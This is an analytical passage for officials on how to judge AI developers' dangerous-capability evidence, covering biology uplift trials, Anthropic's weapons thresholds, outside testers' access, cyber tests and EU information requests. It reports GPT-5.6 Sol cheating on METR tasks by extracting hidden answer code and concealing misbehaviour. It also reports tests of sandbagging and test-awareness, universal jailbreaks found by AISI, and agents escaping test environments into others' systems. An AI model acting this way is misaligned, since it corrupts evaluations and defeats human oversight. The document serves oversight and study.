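The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which also shows how easily people can misread a small difference. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind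 and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each person was in.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. This does not prove that AI gives novices no help, though a developer could be tempted to cite it as proof.

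The trial can't support that conclusion, because so few people finished. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI making it more than two and a half times as high.

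Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, much higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even if AI tripled the odds, a trial like this would miss the effect about a quarter of the time.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. This analysis makes better use of the data than the main outcome does, but it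 deserves less weight because they chose it after the trial.

A developer could fairly cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at most on a typical laboratory task. A fivefold uplift, for example, is well outside the interval. The trial doesn't establish how much uplift should worry a regulator. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it gives an official some idea of how large an effect a trial should be able to detect.

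The trial also shows why a high benchmark score may overstate the danger. METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave people wrong DNA sequences. If the trial had existed at the time, OpenAI could have used evidence like this to explain why o3's scores didn't put it at High.

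Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. More skilled users with newer models might get much more help. But the researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't.

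### Newer studies of human uplift

No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models by November 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found far more uplift, but on computer-based work with 2025 models. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

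The two studies are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares them and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The laboratory trial is more relevant if a company's threat model is a novice working alone at a bench. The computer-based study may be a better guide if the threat is a team that has laboratory skills but lacks design expertise, although its participants were also novices. A developer that cites only one of the studies should explain why that study fits its threat model.

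Developers' own trials are usually much smaller. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with reporting a human uplift trial. In that trial, which tested Claude 4 on bioweapons, each group had only eight to ten people, who were given up to two days to draft a plan.

Officials should watch for developers drawing reassuring conclusions from inconclusive trials. A more recent example is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a trial where participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, relying only on Reflection's Beam model or on a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, yet it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". Those limitations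 are a reason to draw no conclusion. The comparison with Kimi K3 makes sense for judging whether releasing Beam adds to the risk from models that people can already use. But if both models helped equally, the comparison would show no difference, however large the help was. To measure how much either model helped, Reflection would need a group with no AI.

### Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons

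Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported the same judgment for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Mythos is the less restricted version, for vetted users.

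The evidence that Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-1 is fairly strong. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. It did poorly on a test of designing DNA that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. However, Anthropic doubts that this test measures real-world success and plans to drop it. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had crossed CB-1 and that it was treating the model as if it had.

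Anthropic concedes that ability and rests its case on safeguards, which it believes keep the risk "low, but still not negligible". A regulator would therefore need results with the safeguards on that show how often the filters miss dangerous biology requests, how long skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak, and how many customers are exempt from the filters.

For CB-2, Anthropic has to defend a claim that the model lacks a capability, and it acknowledges some uncertainty. It relies heavily on human judgment. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. Reviewers also found that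 the model seldom produced new ideas, made errors of scale, and overstated how well its plans would work until someone challenged it.

Three chemists who disagree this much can't settle the question. A regulator would ask how many experts from each field took part, how long they worked with the model, and whether any of them had the rare knowledge needed to recognise when a rating of 4 was deserved. It would also ask which ratings Anthropic had set in advance as the threshold for CB-2.

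One exercise seems to support the opposite conclusion. Five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and specialists in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the other three, and the best of those three beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in plant disease.

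CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so a regulator would want to know why Anthropic didn't give this result more weight. Anthropic could reply that five teams are too few, that protecting crops differs from designing a weapon, and that the non-specialists were already trained microbiologists. Those are good points, but they are also reasons to doubt that the exercise could have shown that a model had reached CB-2.

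The experts generally tested an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but Anthropic acknowledges that the errors and overconfidence may be worse in that version than in the finished model. Those weaknesses are a large part of its case that the model is below CB-2, so the experts may have tested a version that is worse at the skills in question. Anthropic is also inconsistent in the card, writing in one place that it ran all of these evaluations on the final version and in another that several scores come from the earlier one. A regulator should ask which version produced each result and ask for some of the expert tests to be repeated on the finished model.

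The judgment affects other models too, because Anthropic partly assesses weaker models by comparison. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded overall that the model didn't advance beyond the company's most capable model, and it made a similar comparison for Claude Sonnet 5. If the strongest model is below CB-2, a model that is weaker in every relevant way should be too. But if Anthropic is wrong about the strongest model, the comparison can't establish that the weaker one is below CB-2. It also can't show that a weaker model is below CB-1, since Anthropic treats the stronger models as having passed that threshold.

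Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new text requires a model to be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet. In June 2026 it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged the model to be below CB-2. A regulator should ask Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.1 under both wordings. If the model met the old threshold but not the new one, the claim that it is below CB-2 would depend on the change in definition.

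## Comparing the developer's results with outside tests

Anthropic ran the tests behind its CB-2 claim, judged the results and wrote the threshold. Outside tests make officials less dependent on the developer. Outside testers may try prompts or tools that the developer's staff did not, and they have less to lose if a launch is delayed. A government institute can also run the same tasks on rival companies' unreleased models, which makes the scores easier to compare.

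Outside testers still rely on the developer, which usually decides who gets access before release. How much confidence a result deserves depends on what the testers could examine, how long they had, and whether they were free to publish.

### Grading a tester's access

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't explain what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing it in three separate parts: access to the model, information about the model, and time. They are separate because plenty of one can't fully make up for a lack of another.

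With black-box access, a tester sends the model requests and reads its responses. Black-box access can also include the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and a version of the model that hasn't learned to refuse. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings or some control over them. The tester might use its own data to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that prompts miss. It might also see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which allows a more accurate estimate of ability from fewer attempts. With white-box access, the tester can see and change the model's internal calculations and retrain it towards a goal the tester chooses.

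Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with chain of thought, a version that doesn't refuse, and filters the tester can switch off | Adds further training, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds white-box access and direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work | Adds the developer's test methods and the model's settings in use | Adds full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
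| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

The paper matches the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is the paper's interpretation, which the AI Office may not share. The paper also relies on public information, so companies may give testers more access than it describes.

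Some well-known evaluations fell short of even AL1. For example, outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. Because these testers may miss a dangerous capability, limited access weakens the evidence from a low score much more than the evidence from a high one.

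METR (2026) disclosed enough about its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, for an outsider to grade most of it.

| | What METR reports receiving | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards, plus the raw chain of thought | Most of AL1, with no mention of anything from AL2 |
| Information | A guide to OpenAI's coding tool, answers to a questionnaire about key claims, other benchmark scores, and reports of internal incidents | Part of AL1, with no mention of training data or the system prompt |
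| Time | No figure | Unknown |

METR had AL1 access at best, and would have needed at least 20 business days to qualify for that. By the standard of Charnock and colleagues, the model probably should have been tested at AL2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called the new family "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deeper access when it tested the same model's safeguards. OpenAI let it see the exact wording of the safety policies, the automated monitor's reasoning, and the labels that the filters assigned to each request. Access to those labels counts as AL2. Because access to the same model can vary this much, an official needs to grade the access for each test separately.

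### Britain's simulated network attacks

AISI's best-known test is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that a model must take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

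AISI stopped each network attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more computing might do better. But the test was easier than a real attack in other ways. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, the network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

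These results show that Mythos was well ahead of earlier models, which is consistent with Anthropic's early decision to withhold it from the public. They don't show how much danger it posed to organisations with good security.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the next results, which came within weeks and covered a newer version of Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.6 card, published by OpenAI, includes AISI's results for OpenAI's models.

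| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Result on another network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Did not finish Cooling Tower |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | Finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Reached step 21 of 23 in Doing Life in 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | Reached step 21 of 23 in Doing Life in 3 of 10, but never finished |

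The earlier calculation showed that the rise from three to six could easily be chance. Better evidence that the newer Mythos was more capable is that it was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. By the same method, a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would appear about 7% of the time if the two were equally capable. The two versions of Mythos Preview shared a name, so anyone comparing an outside result with a system card needs to confirm that both describe the same version.

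OpenAI claimed that in its tests the GPT-5.6 models could not carry out complete attacks by themselves against "hardened" (well-protected) targets. Seven successes on The Last Ones don't contradict this, because that network was poorly protected. Doing Life comes closer to testing the claim because it has antivirus software on every machine and no outdated protocols. GPT-5.6 Sol got within two steps of the end three times. However, AISI considers the two networks similarly difficult overall, and both are smaller and simpler than a real company's.

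The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 197 challenges involving current commercial software and hardware. The model solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. It found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including one that let users with read-only access to a database change or delete its data. Irregular still found the model limited against hardened targets, which supports OpenAI's claim. But the claim depends on how OpenAI defines a hardened target, and a regulator could reasonably ask for that definition and for a test against active defenders.

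AISI can also track progress across companies. In November 2025 it estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though AISI did not know whether the jump would last. Such estimates help officials judge claims like Google's that there is enough time before the next round of tests if a model is below an alert threshold.

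### How cheating affected METR's results

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

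| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR called none of the three figures a robust measurement, though there is a case for each. Counting cheating as a failure seems fair because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and finding a way around a test is a useful skill for an attacker. A developer that quoted only the 11.3 hours would be giving the most reassuring of the three figures.

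METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but it is only partly independent because OpenAI supplied those scores.

In the system card, OpenAI stated that the GPT-5.6 models were below the High threshold, but METR's conclusion concerned Critical, the threshold above it. A model could reach High by matching a mid-career research engineer and still be far from automating AI research, so an official can't cite METR as having confirmed OpenAI's claim.

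In the card, OpenAI summarised METR's evaluation and acknowledged that the time-horizon result was not robust, but it left out all three estimates and METR's observation that the model concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence. Where a tester has published its own report, officials should use it instead of the developer's summary.

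Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would hide its abilities, as GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes had. When Apollo gave the model a reason to answer incorrectly, its accuracy didn't drop. This result makes low scores on other tests somewhat more believable. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that it might be in a safety test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the model might be just as aware of being tested but reveal it less often.

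### When outside testers broke the safeguards

OpenAI described the safeguards on GPT-5.6 as its most robust yet and judged that they sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially worked on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, but on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they reported before launch.

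AISI's results were much less reassuring. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of these let the model work through long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI reported, then launched the model. AISI expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

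This narrowed OpenAI's claim considerably. The company could still say that it had addressed the jailbreaks it knew about, but not that skilled attackers would struggle to find new ones. Its best reply is that AISI could see the monitor's reasoning and the filters' labels, which real attackers can't. OpenAI also bans suspicious accounts, and an attacker would need to get past several safeguards repeatedly. AISI could usefully repeat the test with only a customer's access and report how long it took.

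To its credit, OpenAI published this finding itself. An official who read only about the automated search would have thought much more highly of the safeguards.

### Agreement that came with criticism

Outside reviewers sometimes agree with a developer's conclusion but question some of its evidence. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it warned that the model may have recognised some of Anthropic's tests, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

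METR was more critical of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating AI research was very low. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be useful. The company instead relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

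In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluator identified several problems with the survey:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", which covers both a negligible chance and a nearly even one.
- The survey's opening line told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule the capability in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
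- Five employees initially gave answers other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but did not do the same with those whose answers implied less risk.
- Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

The last point contradicted a statement Anthropic had published. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft review in April. By 27 April, METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement, so it wrote one review of the original report and another that assumed the correction. An official citing the survey should check which version of Anthropic's report is current.

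METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. A developer could truthfully announce that METR had endorsed its conclusion without disclosing that METR considered the developer's evidence inadequate.

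### Payment, choice of tests and the right to publish

METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept model access and free usage from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Refusing payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' goodwill to test models before release. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists, 12 were partnerships with the developer, and the other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. None covered a model from Google, Meta or xAI, so the absence of a METR evaluation is not evidence that a model is safe or dangerous.

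AISI, METR and Irregular used their own tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made it harder for OpenAI to steer them towards easy tasks. But OpenAI chose which testers to work with and which versions of the model to give them.

METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that this review was meant to check for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic could veto publication of the review of the employee survey, though it made no redactions.

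There is no evidence that either company used these powers to suppress criticism in the two reviews, and METR published a lot of it. But readers can't see reports that a developer has blocked. Officials should therefore ask each developer to list everyone who tested the model, including testers whose results haven't been published, and any changes the developer requested.

Outside evaluators can get better terms from developers. METR had more private information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work when it produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

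Government testers avoid the problem of payment but can still depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major models before and after release. That December the center and its British counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. Charnock and colleagues report that both companies have let the two institutes examine their safety filters in detail. But a voluntary agreement doesn't let the center insist on more access or time. The center has also stopped publishing its research, so state officials can't use its findings to check a developer's claims.

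### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could follow a model through training and internal use, whereas most outside testers see only a nearly finished version.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. A model can cause harm inside a company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo had an interest in the idea because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but METR had independently concluded that some of its questions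 about GPT-5.6 Sol were impossible to answer without deep access to internal systems.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. This would suit a regulator well because each finding would refer to a specific claim.

The companies' first arrangements show that independence is hard to secure. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying it directly. The two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

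Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which designed the virology test discussed earlier. It wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

The main dispute was over the right to publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, though Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves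 the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

Under Anthropic's terms, an official should give more weight to a METR report than to one from a new evaluator that needs the company's approval. OpenAI's terms are reasonable if evaluators can also describe what kind of material the company removed. Otherwise, "confidential information" could include facts a reader needs to judge the risk.

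Evaluators also need employees to speak to them freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, which could make an evaluator's interviews less informative.

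OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord sets a weaker standard than Altman's pledge, so whether OpenAI has kept its commitments on outside evaluation may depend on which commitment is meant.

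### How others have used the results

For officials looking for a precedent, a regulator's use of an outside test differs from the many other uses. AISI used its Mythos results to advise organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, and directed them to a government security scheme. This was only advice, since AISI isn't a regulator. The law firm Stephenson Harwood observed that governments had wanted independent verification of Mythos. That explains why AISI's test mattered to them, but not what any regulator did with the results.

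Journalists have used AISI's tests to support quite different stories. In April, Tom Quinn cited AISI's uncertainty about well-defended systems as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claims about the threat from Mythos. A month later, Shah used the newer results to report that the model was advancing rapidly. Both articles fairly reported what AISI had found at the time, but neither replaces AISI's own description of the test. Testers also speak to legislators, as Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, did when he addressed the US Senate on misaligned AI. His remarks may influence future law, but they don't establish whether a developer's claim about a particular model is true.

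Financial supervisors have a direct interest in these tests because one of the three catastrophic cyberattacks OpenAI prepares for is a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. A supervisor could use AISI's results to ask whether a bank has any small, poorly protected networks that a model could take over. But AISI's networks had no active defenders, so to judge whether the bank's main systems were safe, the supervisor would need a test on a network defended like a bank's.

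## Obtaining the evidence that is not published

Some of the evidence for a safety claim exists only in the developer's records. Only Google knows whether it had finished Gemini 2.5 Pro's dangerous-capability tests by the release date, and only Anthropic knows which version of Mythos 5.1 produced each score. A regulator can see such records if the developer has to file them or if the regulator has the power to demand them. Both conditions hold for the European Commission. US state officials automatically receive much less and mostly depend on general powers of investigation for the rest.

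### The confidential report to the AI Office

The Model Report goes well beyond a typical system card. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice agrees to include:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it expects people to use it;
- the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, with its safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
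- the risks it identified, how it tested for them, the results and the safeguards;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and resources that its own testers and outside evaluators had;
- any reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.

Some of this information is not available to the public. When Reed and colleagues graded three system cards from 2025, they found that none specified what combination of results would have changed the developer's conclusion. A Model Report should come close to specifying this, because the company must describe when its reasons would stop applying.

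The five random samples help an official check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a fixable problem, such as answers in the wrong format. But if one failure in ten came from a formatting problem, five randomly chosen failures would include no example of it about 59% of the time (0.9^5). The Code allows the AI Office to ask for more samples, and the Office should do so for any test that is central to a safety claim.

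The report is due when the model goes on the EU market, but a company that uses the 15-business-day extension can send an interim version first. That version must include the company's reasons for release but not its full test documentation, so for about three weeks the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence. Signatories also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

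### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require documents and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer has complied. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal summary, says each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A formal request is therefore worth sending even to a company that would answer an informal one, because the company then risks a fine for careless answers.

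The Commission can also interview employees during an investigation, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. An interview could reveal information missing from documents, such as whether staff thought they had enough time to test a model. Employees can also report concerns on their own initiative through the Commission's confidential whistleblower tool.

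Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if the documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Act's recitals, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), provide for independent experts to carry out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall the model.

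Before it could use these powers, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested that model. Since August, the Commission has been able to insist on access.

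The Commission also needs somewhere to run the tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. There is no public sign that the Commission has evaluated or restricted a model under the new powers. In December 2026 a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information".

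### The requests sent so far

The Commission sent its first binding requests within a month of gaining the power. The table shows what is publicly known about them as of early December 2026.

| Sent | Recipients | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | Some developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of models on the market | The companies replied, and the AI Office was analysing the answers in November |
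| Late August | More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content | Copyright and training data | None announced |
| 6 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments | The companies replied, and the Commission was assessing the answers in December |

Press accounts of the requests disagree on some details. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date must be closer, since Borak's report appeared three days before the date Mondaq gives. Borak's figure of more than 30 companies covers all the requests, while Mondaq attributes it to the copyright requests alone, so it would be wrong to cite it as the number of companies that had to explain their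 safety testing.

The Commission did not initially name the companies that received the safety requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some providers had received no requests because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. By October, press reports such as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

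It is less clear when the Commission first asked about the summer's incidents, in which both companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relying on Euronews, reported in October that the requests concerned the incidents and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Virkkunen said those requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring, which matches the August questions. The best evidence is her later statement, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents on the previous Friday, 6 November.

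In those questions the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected the EU. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has not published its deadlines. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission received the replies on 24 November, 18 days after the November questions, but KultureGeek is the only source for that date.

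The Commission may next take the more serious step of opening formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to do so in December or January, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission had not confirmed this.

The requests are a useful but limited precedent for checking dangerous-capability evaluations. The August questions about outside evaluation are the most relevant, since the answers could show how much access testers actually had. But from what is publicly known, the Commission asked about companies' general practices and doesn't appear to have requested the evidence behind a specific claim in a system card.

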